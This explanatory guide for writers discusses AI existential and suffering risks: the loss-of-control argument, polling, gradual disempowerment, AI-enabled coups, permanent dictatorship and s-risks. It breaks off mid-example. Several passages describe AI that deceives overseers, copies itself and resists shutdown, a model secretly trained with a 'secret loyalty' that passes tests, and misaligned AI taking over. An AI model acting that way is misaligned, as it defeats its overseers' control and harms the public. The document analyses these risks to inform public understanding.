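# How to introduce unfamiliar existential and suffering risks from AI to general readers

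## The main argument and the scenarios most people have not heard

Public writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence mostly rests on the argument that people may soon build machines more capable than themselves without knowing how to control them, and may not get a second try if that goes wrong. Some writers also describe a particular catastrophe that few readers have heard of, such as a slow loss of human influence over the economy and government, a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, or suffering on an unprecedented scale. To decide whether such a description helps a short piece for general readers, a writer or editor needs to know what the main argument claims, how the catastrophe relates to it, and how much their readers have already heard.

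### The argument in four steps

1. Companies are trying to build AI that is more capable than people. The usual name for it is superintelligence.
2. Nobody can yet reliably make such a system do what its makers intend.
3. A failure could be permanent.
4. So the precautions have to come first.

People inside the industry have stated the first two steps. One researcher who left Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in September 2026 described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards superintelligence. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who still leads work there on alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want), replied that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that some readers took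 his reply as an attempt to market the company through fear, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. But telling the public that the central problem remains unsolved would be an odd way for a firm's own safety researcher to promote the firm.

Step three separates this worry from ordinary worries about new technology. Engineers usually learn from accidents. After a plane crashes, investigators find the fault and the next plane is safer. This works because the engineers are still in charge after the crash. They might lose control of an AI system that could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. If he is right, people could no longer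 use trial and error when they wanted it most, and step four follows.

A reader can reject any step of the argument. Superhuman AI may be much further away than the companies hope, ordinary engineering may produce ways to control it, or people may notice trouble early enough to correct it. Someone could also accept the first three steps and reject the fourth because they think a less careful rival will build superhuman AI anyway. This is roughly how the departing researcher described the reasoning at Anthropic. The argument also leaves open which precautions to take, so a person can accept all of it and still oppose a ban.

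*How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives the argument in two sentences: many experts believe that people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and this is concerning because there is a good chance that we won't be able to control what they do. This version covers steps one and two but omits permanence and precaution. Omitting permanence weakens the argument, because someone who hears only the short version can reasonably reply that programmers will fix the system when it misbehaves, as they fix other software. The short version also relies on a forecast by experts, while the longer one starts from companies' declared aims, which are harder for a sceptic to dispute. The Center wrote its two sentences for conversation, where the speaker can add the rest when somebody asks. Readers of a printed paragraph can't ask, so it needs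 at least one more sentence, about permanence.

### Existential risk includes futures with survivors

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Newcomers tend to hear only the part about extinction. But a world with billions of living people would also count as an existential catastrophe if, for example, they lived under a regime that nobody could ever remove, or if machines made every important decision and people could never take that power back. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be terrible, but it would not count if the survivors rebuilt, because the loss of prospects would not be permanent.

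Christiano's warning that "most people could die" after a permanent loss of control shows why the distinction is useful. By the definition above, the loss of control is already the existential catastrophe, whether or not the deaths follow.

The Center for AI Safety would rather people say "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" than "existential risk". Both are plainer, but neither means the same thing. "Human extinction" excludes every future with survivors, including several of the unfamiliar scenarios. "Worst-case outcomes" is so vague that a reader could take it to mean a bad recession.

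A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far.

### An argument can outlive any one scenario

The four steps don't explain how the harm would happen. A scenario does this by describing one specific way a catastrophe could come about, and it is not a forecast unless its author says so. For example, an AI system might design a new pathogen to remove human opposition, or people might gradually become unnecessary to the economy.

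To refute the main argument about AI, a critic has to attack one of its four steps, because ruling out a single scenario leaves the others possible. Similarly, a fire inspector who finds a theatre's only exit locked can close the building without knowing where a fire would start. Proving that the wiring is sound rules out one cause of fire but leaves the exit locked. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a scenario needs five things to happen in a row, each with a 70% chance given the ones before. Its probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If a critic shows that one of the five is impossible, the scenario's probability drops to zero, but the overall probability of catastrophe drops by at most 17 percentage points. It drops by less if the same failure of control would have led to disaster some other way.

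Advocates sometimes overstate this independence. If every route anyone can describe turned out to be blocked, a sensible person would start to doubt step three, so readers are entitled to ask for at least one coherent route. Newspapers asked for one almost at once in September 2026. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* appeared the same week as the resignation at Anthropic.

Some scenarios also do not depend on the argument. Axios points out that "doom" covers several paths, including people using powerful AI as a weapon and systems slipping out of control. Johanna, whose Oxford master's dissertation tested articles about AI risk on 1,200 Americans, described the same two routes to her readers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse does not need step two. A would-be dictator wants an AI that reliably does what it is told, so solving the control problem would not stop him. The four steps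 therefore do not support a warning about dictatorship, and a writer who uses dictatorship to illustrate them needs to give a separate reason to worry about it.

Probabilities labelled "p(doom)" are loose in the same way. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios lists this alongside the 10% to 20% that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given for extinction, and the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure does not necessarily refer to extinction, and only Hubinger's has a time frame. Averaging these figures, or quoting one for a scenario it was not meant to describe, would therefore be misleading.

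### How much readers already know

Until recently, a writer could assume that the whole subject was new to readers. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, by a small nonprofit called the Existential Risk Observatory, reports surveys asking Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years. The nonprofit counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. That share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched. It was 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% by late August 2026.

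These numbers are rough. The Observatory uses samples of 300 people from Prolific, an online panel, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five points either way on the latest figure. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise, though the rise from 24% to 34% probably is not. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the write-up of the December 2025 survey, Otto conceded that some respondents do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. He trusted the upward trend more than any single value, which seems right.

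Prompted questions give higher figures than unprompted ones. In 2023, YouGov showed Americans a list of threats and let them pick up to three likely causes of extinction. About 17% picked AI or robots, against 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change (Rethink Priorities, 2024). In the same year, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimated majority support for it in every age group. So when about one American in eight thought of AI unprompted, most would agree with the statement if they were shown it. Many of them may still be unable to explain why it might be true.

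By the autumn of 2026 pollsters were asking directly about extinction, and their headline numbers ranged from a third of the public to almost three quarters. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% of them "very" and 35% "somewhat". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) takes its figure from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks that figure down into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. In the newest of these polls, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) on October 21, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

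The poll results are closer than they seem. Politico's top two answers add up to 37%, close to the ABC figure and to the share who told Quinnipiac they were "very concerned". Probably more than a third of Americans think the danger is serious, and perhaps another third think it is possible but aren't sure how much to worry.

Most people also worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. In the ABC poll, extinction came below every other risk that respondents rated, with hacking at 73% and lost jobs at 65%. In Chapman University's yearly survey of fears, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI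 harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans do worry about models acting on their own to harm people, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. But a reader who is already anxious about AI is more likely to be thinking of people misusing it than of the main argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, ranked existential risk as the weakest theme.

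In the ABC poll, about 62% of respondents see a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Personal dependence is much narrower than a whole society losing its influence, but a writer can use it to introduce that less familiar scenario. The poll's headline findings include nothing similar that a writer could use to introduce suffering on a vast scale.

### September 2026

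On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger backed him publicly, with the estimate of over 10%. The resignation changed how many people had heard of the subject. The Observatory measured its 34% shortly before it, and the Quinnipiac, Politico and ABC polls all came after.

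Axios counted more than 110 million views of Coxon's post within the week, and Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* put the count at over 170 million a week later. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him. The singer Sheryl Crow mentioned his departure on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked Matt Damon about human extinction. Other employees had left the same companies with similar warnings, one as recently as February, but drew far less attention. Understanding AI does not claim to know why this post spread so widely, but notes that a summer of news about companies struggling to control their AI agents had made the public more receptive. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* adds that nonprofits long concerned with catastrophe quickly amplified the message, which some supporters of faster AI development took as proof of a coordinated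 campaign. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

The burst does not seem to have changed every opinion. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The burst also spread mostly the conclusion. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* put it this way: "The extinction line is the one that traveled." Coxon told CNN that today's models carry no risk of extinction, and Hubinger wrote that he was worried about a future superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. Those qualifications are part of the reasoning, and a reader who missed them may think that experts expect the current version of ChatGPT to kill people.

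So a writer now meets many readers who know that some experts fear extinction and who could not say why. A short piece may be the only chance to supply the reason, and an unfamiliar scenario competes with it for the same few lines. Consider this sentence:

> Companies are racing to build AI that nobody knows how to control, and that AI might one day create billions of digital minds in endless pain.

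The first twelve words cover steps one and two. The other fifteen describe a scenario about digital minds (computer systems that have experiences, if such systems are possible), and the sentence leaves out permanence and precaution. To accept the second half, a reader has to believe that a computer can feel pain, that an uncontrolled AI would create such computers, and that it would make them suffer. The sentence gives no support for any of these large claims. A reader who tells a friend about the article the next day may well say that some people are afraid of tortured software, and not mention that companies cannot yet control what they are building.

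## Gradual loss of control, seized power and permanent dictatorship

Several of the less familiar scenarios need neither digital minds nor a hostile machine. People might gradually lose their influence, a few people might use AI to seize a country, a regime might become impossible to remove, or many smaller harms might wear down the institutions that normally deal with harm. Each of these could end in an existential catastrophe with billions of people still alive. But they draw on different parts of the main argument, and two of them work best if engineers have already learned to control AI, so a writer can't use them interchangeably as illustrations.

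### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments, companies and culture serve people as well as they do partly because people push for it when they vote, complain or shop elsewhere, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers and clerks, an army needs soldiers, and a company needs staff who might leave. It is easy to overlook how much influence this gives people, because no country has ever run without them.

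From there the scenario runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more jobs.
2. Companies and public bodies hand those jobs over, because the ones that refuse fall behind.
3. Wages, taxes on wages and the threat of a strike all shrink, which leaves employers and governments with less reason to care what people want.
4. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. For example, automated companies lobby the government, which then writes rules that suit them.
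5. People can no longer command resources or change what happens, and have no realistic way back.

This can happen without anyone planning it. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that investors would ask why they should fund human staff when a fully automated rival pays better returns.

The third stage has a rough precedent in rentier states, which live on oil or other resources instead of taxes. Rulers who don't need their citizens' money often give them less say. Norway is an exception, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and stayed one. But Norway still needs its workers, so it only shows that a state can do without some of its citizens' money and remain decent.

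Culture might change too. Tom Davidson, a researcher who disputes much of the paper, accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work tended to disappear along with them. If machines did the work, ideas that are bad for people could spread without ruining the economy they depend on.

People could get richer while their share of wealth and influence fell towards zero, or they could lose even the means to feed themselves. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes the second outcome in a story. Robots become the main producers and consumers, landowners earn more from solar panels than from crops, and most people starve although nobody set out to kill them. Robots also win legal rights and hold office in the story, so a writer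 who uses it makes claims that Kulveit's argument does not require.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both real influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI doesn't meet that definition by itself, because people can delegate a task and keep the power to change the instructions. An airline passenger, for example, doesn't fly the plane but does choose where to go. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. The danger is that humans end up more like the British monarch, who still formally approves every law but has not refused one since 1708.

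Of the main argument's four steps, the scenario needs a weak form of step one, in which AI only has to be good enough to replace most workers, and step three, permanence. Whether it needs step two is disputed. Wiblin, interviewing Duvenaud, objected that if people own all the AIs, they also receive all the profits. Duvenaud answered that an AI perfectly loyal to its user does not stop the competition that pushes everyone to automate. Kulveit adds, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, that powerful companies and governments will build the most capable systems, which may well be loyal to those institutions and not to the public. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the scenario depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people ending up with the power. He may be right about many of them. Someone with no shares and no job would depend on whoever owns the machines, which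 is much like the power grabs he worries about more.

The scenario adds fairly strong assumptions. Competition has to put anyone who keeps people in charge at a disadvantage, and institutions have to serve people mainly because they need people, and less because of law, habit or conscience. Attempts to repair the damage also have to fail in the economy, politics and culture at about the same time.

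The most serious objection is to that last assumption. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. A coup or an AI takeover may leave no time to react, but a slow decline would. He adds that handing decisions to AI that really is aligned could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit replies that the proposed fixes tend to rely on one another. When he says that people will lose their wages, others answer that the state will redistribute money, and when he says that the state will need people less, they answer that culture and democracy will protect them. Each answer is reasonable alone, but each relies on an institution that is itself coming to need people less. This explains how all the fixes could fail together, but not why people with decades of warning would let that happen. The objection probably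 makes the scenario much less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

There is little evidence from the present. Kulveit and colleagues presented the argument at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper, which argues a case rather than reporting an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests what an early stage might look like. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with fully independent AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, the drift could begin while humans are still doing some of the work. The study treats deferring to a chatbot as harmless in many cases, and Kulveit's scenario as far more permanent.

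The shortening "AI slowly takes over" makes all this false, because it suggests machines creeping towards power while people fail to notice. In the scenario, people hand over the work by choice, often for good reasons. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* keeps this in a single sentence by saying that we "voluntarily grant them more and more power". The Decoder's *Study warns* opens with the claim that gradual advances in AI could erode human control over society's core systems. That is faithful to the paper, but a reader has to guess how it would happen. Krueger (2026), another of the co-authors, writes only that humanity could lose its power and go extinct quickly or "more gradually", which tells a newcomer even less. A one-sentence summary needs the choice, the reason it matters and the difficulty of reversing it:

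> Companies and governments may hand so much work to AI that they stop needing people, and people may then have no way to make them listen.

### A small group seizes power

In August 1991, Soviet officials who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev abandoned their coup after three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A coup needs thousands of people to follow orders, and any of them can refuse.

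Davidson et al.'s *AI-enabled coups* (2025) warns that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson distinguishes three routes. Plotters could subvert the AI in an existing army, a private group could build its own automated force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle courts and other checks, perhaps by giving AI the jobs of officials who would have objected.

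A plot to seize power could start years before anyone notices. Suppose an executive at an AI company secretly trains a model to put his orders above everyone else's. The model behaves normally in tests, and the army and several ministries buy it. When he gives the order, systems that their owners believed were separate all obey him. Davidson calls this hidden obedience a "secret loyalty". It would be hard to detect because the developer can build it in before any customer sees the product.

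Like other kinds of misuse, a power grab can happen even if AI remains under human control. It requires step one, or at least AI capable enough to replace soldiers and officials, and the opposite of step two, since the AI must obey the plotters. Step three applies only if nobody can ever remove the new rulers. The precautions also differ, since rules about who may give orders to an automated army might help where better alignment research would not.

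*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a trade-off between the two dangers in its title. If AI as capable as people is misaligned, it may seize power for itself, and if it is aligned, people may misuse it. The paper acknowledges that with luck humanity could avoid both. The dangers can also occur together. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to monitor it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, the plotter would already have done most of the work it needed to take over.

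Besides capable and obedient AI, the scenario assumes that a small group has access to systems others lack, and that nobody discovers the plot or matches the group's strength in time. Sceptics can fairly say that power is spread too widely for this. Rival companies have models nearly as good, governments have armies, and other countries would react. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that at the start of his scenario no single actor could defy the rest of the world with impunity.

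But the rivals may not stay close, because a small lead might grow quickly once AI does most AI research. A coup also only has to succeed at home, where a few days can decide it, and foreign governments watched many twentieth-century coups without stopping them. The objection therefore seems strong when a company tries to conquer a country from scratch, but much weaker when a head of state who already commands the army tries to seize power.

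"AI could overthrow the government" blames the wrong party. "Dictators could use AI" is accurate but tells readers little, since dictators use every technology they can get. A summary has to keep the human culprit and explain what AI changes for him:

> A president with an obedient robot army would not need soldiers who might refuse an order.

If a text says that nobody can control AI and then warns that someone could use AI to seize power, readers will notice the contradiction. A phrase such as "even AI that does what its owners want" removes it.

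### A regime that nobody can remove

In the existential scenario, lock-in means a state of affairs that can no longer be changed. Sociologists also use the word for arrangements that are merely hard to leave. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), seems to use it in this weaker sense, listing lock-in with other social processes that could redirect the development of AI.

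Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died and his heirs quarrelled, because officers turned on him, because crowds protested and the police wouldn't shoot, or because a foreign army invaded. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees watching a population of 16 million. On October 9, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway, and the security forces let them pass.

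AI could block most of these exits. Software could read every message and recognise every face, so the regime could imprison organisers before they marched. Bales notes that states can already use surveillance to identify protesters. Kulveit and colleagues add that a regime with automated security forces would no longer depend on troops who might side with the crowd. Even the ruler's death might not end the regime, because he could leave instructions for an AI to carry out indefinitely, with no fight among heirs over the succession.

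Values could be locked in without a dictator. If the British Parliament of 1750 had been able to enforce its laws forever, slavery might still be legal in what were then its colonies. Most of its members would have thought they were protecting a good system. A benevolent government that permanently fixed today's values might preserve a similar mistake that nobody alive can see.

A permanent dictatorship depends on steps one and three, and it requires engineers to do even better at step two than they would for a coup. The AI must follow the same instructions for centuries, through repairs, upgrades and unforeseen situations, whereas coup plotters need it to obey for only a week. The regime must also have no outside rival able to bring it down.

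The obvious objection is that "permanent" is a very strong claim. If a regime has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and only a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk below about 0.07%, which is far lower than any government has achieved.

Defenders can reply that the past is a poor guide because the threats to dictators came largely from heirs, officers and crowds, and AI would remove those threats. I think this holds inside the country, but foreign rivals would remain a threat unless the regime governed the whole world or shared it with a few equally secure regimes. Bales considers both possibilities, and argues that if such a concentration of power persisted, humanity would lose the good future it might have had, even if daily life were bearable. But a dictatorship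 that its own citizens can never remove is much more plausible than one that rules everybody forever, and only the second clearly counts as existential.

Two common short descriptions of this risk are misleading. "AI could strengthen dictators" leaves out permanence, so it sounds like an ordinary political problem that voters might expect a later government to fix. "AI dictatorship" makes many readers picture a machine ruling. It is more accurate to say that people would rule, that AI would let them block the usual ways of removing them, and that their regime could last forever. The word "could" is necessary, given the arithmetic.

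### Harms that make each other worse

Bales's own scenario begins in a world much like the present one. He assumes that many governments and companies still share power, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. A reader who finds superintelligence far-fetched can accept these assumptions.

He then makes three claims. The first is that AI will cause several different harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, lost jobs and easier access to biological weapons. The second is that these harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately. The third is that the combined damage could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. To illustrate it with made-up numbers, if cyberattacks alone would do 10 points of damage and disinformation alone another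 10, he expects the two together to do far more than 20.

The reason is that some harms damage a society's ability to deal with the others. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Emergencies use up the people and money that the next emergency will need. In Britain, Covid at its worst left the health service little spare capacity.
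- Rich people can protect themselves, for example in private hospitals, and so have less reason to fix what is broken for everyone else.
- Disinformation makes it hard for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

A weakened society could then reach catastrophe through extreme concentration of power or through handing too many decisions to AI. A power-seeking AI could also overthrow it more easily. Part of the danger of the polycrisis is that it could lead to these other scenarios, so a writer who lists it as an independent danger counts some of the same risk twice.

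In related work summarised by Jedlička, Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts sudden, "decisive" catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights slowly combine until society collapses permanently. Both versions need step three, permanence. They need only a loose form of step one, in which AI becomes more capable and widespread but doesn't have to exceed people at everything. Step two matters only if the story ends with AI seizing power. Bales has dropped his opening assumptions by that point, which is legitimate because he meant them to describe how things start.

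Jedlička argues, against both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, that scenarios of this kind include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that makes them better. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, strike, vote and smash things, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Bales partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, which would then reduce other harms. He sets this aside because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will.

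His best reply is that opposition also needs money, trusted information and working institutions, the same things the harms would damage. That shows how correction could fail but gives no reason to expect that it will, and Jedlička's point is a strong objection to presenting the slide as the default outcome. Jedlička still expects major social conflict as people anticipate advanced AI, possibly before it arrives, and some of the worst disruption could come from that.

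The scenario depends on harms that make one another worse, so the usual summary, "lots of small AI harms add up", gets the mechanism wrong. A reader who hears it can reply that society already copes with lots of small harms. Kasirzadeh's comparison with a frog in slowly heating water suggests that nobody notices the danger, whereas in Bales's account people may notice but be too divided or exhausted to act. The comparison is also untrue of real frogs, which jump out. A short summary should say that each problem makes the others harder to fix. It should also say that society might never recover, because otherwise it describes only a temporary crisis.

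### Shared premises and added assumptions

The table covers only the first three steps because the fourth, that precautions have to come first, follows in each of these scenarios if its other premises hold. The precautions would differ between scenarios.

| Scenario | Premises shared with the main argument | Assumptions it adds | Nearest present-day parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | A weak form of step one (AI can replace most workers) and step three; people dispute whether it needs step two | Competition punishes those who keep people in charge; institutions serve people mainly because they need them; repairs fail everywhere at once | Oil states whose rulers don't depend on taxpayers |
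| A small group seizes power | Step one; step three only if nobody can ever remove the group; needs the opposite of step two | AI obeys the plotters and replaces soldiers and officials; few others have equal access; nobody stops the plot in time | A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop most advanced AI |
| Permanent dictatorship or locked-in values | Steps one and three; needs the opposite of step two for centuries | Surveillance and enforcement work without human staff; the AI's instructions never drift; no outside rival can intervene | States that identify protesters through surveillance |
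| Interacting harms | Step three; step one loosely; step two only if AI seizes power at the end | Harms worsen one another; damage outruns society's ability to repair it | Covid, which left British health services little capacity for other emergencies |

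## Suffering risks: what they claim and how likely they are thought to be

Suffering risks (s-risks) are about how much pain the future contains, whoever is in charge, while the scenarios above are about who holds power and whether anyone can take it back. Writers use the term for very different outcomes, from a mostly happy future that includes a great deal of misery to a universe that contains little but misery. Readers can't interpret an estimate of how likely s-risks are unless the writer says which of these outcomes it covers.

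### More suffering than ever, or worse than extinction

The best-known definition of suffering risks comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), which describes them as events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than Earth has seen in its whole history. The Center, a research group that works on preventing such events, later redefined them as events that would cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", measured against all the future suffering that people could influence. Under the new definition, an event could cause more suffering than all of history and still not count, if that future suffering is large enough.

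A forum post, *s risks fates worse than extinction*, uses a different threshold. It describes a risk that affects more beings than would otherwise exist and makes their lives worse than never existing.

"More suffering than ever" is a much easier condition to meet than "worse than extinction". Suppose people settle other planets, where a thousand times as many people and animals live as have ever lived on Earth, and medicine and kinder laws cut the suffering in an average life by 90%. Those planets would contain a hundred times as much suffering as all of Earth's history. That would meet the 2016 definition, but hardly anyone would say that extinction would have been better.

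Althaus and Gloor accept this consequence. In their example, 10²⁵ unhappy beings live in a future that also holds 10³⁵ happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so at the same ratio today's Earth would probably not have a single unhappy person. But 10²⁵ is more than a thousand trillion times the number of people now alive. Althaus and Gloor call this an s-risk but not an existential risk, because humanity would have achieved nearly everything it could. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers from AI, treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk. The two texts therefore differ on mixed futures. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), the philosopher Knutsson says people generally count such futures as s-risks if they contain vast amounts of severe suffering.

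The probability depends heavily on which meaning of "suffering risk" is used. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks*, a problem profile for people choosing a career, says the future will very likely contain some suffering, potentially far more than Earth has seen so far. 80,000 Hours also guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely. A writer who attaches the first probability to the second meaning would present outcomes worse than extinction as very likely, which neither estimate supports.

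### Cruelty, side effects and nature

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the possible causes into three types. An agential s-risk comes from someone who wants the victims to suffer, such as a ruler who hates a religious minority and has the technology to torment its members without end. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of something else. Factory farming works this way on a smaller scale, since farmers don't want hens to suffer but the cheapest way to produce eggs makes them suffer. A natural s-risk arises without anyone causing it. If animals live on many planets, they may be starving, falling ill and eating one another, as they do on Earth.

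Incidental and natural suffering differ in whether someone caused the suffering. If people carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental. He finds the natural type the least worrying, because astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering.

He also warns against taking any of his examples as a forecast. They are informed guesses, and together they might make up only a small part of the real risk, much as a medieval scholar listing future weapons would have missed the atomic bomb. He keeps the examples brief so that readers don't remember one vividly and assume it is typical.

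AI appears mostly in the first two types, through four main mechanisms.

### Threats between powerful AI systems

An AI could cause enormous suffering without wanting any, if it used suffering as a threat. The sequence would be roughly this:

1. Rival companies or countries build AI systems that control large resources and want incompatible things.
2. One system cares whether people or digital minds suffer, perhaps because its makers succeeded in giving it good values.
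3. Another system threatens to make many of them suffer unless it gets its way.
4. The first refuses, because it suspects a bluff or because giving in would invite more threats.
5. The second carries out the threat so that others will believe the next one.

Both sides end up worse off than if they had made a deal. DiGiovanni argues in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that even very intelligent systems might fail to make one, because the reasons rational people have for fighting wars that leave everyone poorer could also apply to AI. For example, each side may misjudge how strong or determined the other is, or have no way to trust its promises. Systems trained separately by different companies might also disagree about what a fair bargain is.

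AI systems could be better at this than people. Two programs might be able to verify each other's promises by inspecting each other's code, which two presidents can't do. It is also somewhat reassuring that nuclear states have threatened one another's cities for decades and none has carried out the threat. But this record covers only a few states and includes some close calls. The mechanism seems possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

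Researchers are looking for ways to make such threats harmless. One proposal is to give an AI a second outcome to avoid that hurts nobody, so that an extortionist would threaten that instead.

### Digital minds as tools

Suppose a computer system can have experiences, and a company builds one without realising or caring that it can. Software is cheap to copy, so the company soon runs millions of copies. Suppose also that the work, or the training for it, feels bad to them. Nobody intends this, and the customers see only a fast, inexpensive service.

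*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes billions or even trillions of such minds working without rest, for purposes as trivial as marketing. Scientific research could also cause suffering. A researcher who simulated the evolution of life in enough detail might create animals that really starve, and stopping their hunger would spoil the experiment.

The creator could also be an AI that has escaped human control. Althaus and Gloor suggest that such an AI might build factories, supercomputers and fleets of worker machines across space for its own purposes. If some of the programs running on them could suffer, the AI would have no reason to prevent it. Digital suffering can therefore result from the loss of control described in the main argument, but it can also happen even if companies keep full control of their AI.

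The likelihood of this scenario depends a lot on how hard it is to build a digital mind that works well and doesn't suffer. DiGiovanni thinks the scenario is unlikely by default if this is very easy. If it is expensive, some owners won't pay for it. Hens can't tell a farmer to redesign them, whereas a digital mind might be able to ask for changes or make them itself, and a contented one might do better work. But a hen looks like something that can feel pain and a program that schedules deliveries doesn't, so the program's owner might never think to ask whether it suffers.

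### Cruel people with lasting power

A permanent dictatorship would be cruel under some rulers. DiGiovanni points to research on four personality traits that tend to occur together: sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). People who enjoy causing pain may therefore also be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually keen to gain power, which would make them more common among rulers than among the public.

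Sadism is rare, and a desire for revenge may matter more. Many ordinary people feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer beyond what deterrence requires. A ruler who shared that feeling and had an automated police force could punish enemies for as long as technology kept them alive.

A cruel world government confined to Earth, however horrific, would meet the usual definition of an s-risk only if it lasted a very long time or made life far worse than in the past. Roughly 100 billion people have ever been born. If ten billion people lived under such a government at a time, with lives of 80 years, it would take 800 years for another 100 billion to live under it. This comparison leaves out all the animals that have suffered on Earth. The versions that researchers worry about most therefore tend to add space travel or digital minds.

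Like the other power grabs, this needs AI that obeys, so better control over AI would not prevent it.

### The near miss

Most goals an AI could end up with have nothing to do with suffering. An AI with such a goal might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to torment them. In a near miss, the designers succeed in teaching the AI to pay close attention to suffering but make a mistake about what it should do.

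Imagine a hospital that lets an AI set painkiller doses for 1,000 patients. The AI measures each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and adds the numbers to get a total, P. The programmers want little pain, so they define the AI's score as −P, and the AI does whatever raises its score. The best possible score is 0, when no patient is in pain.

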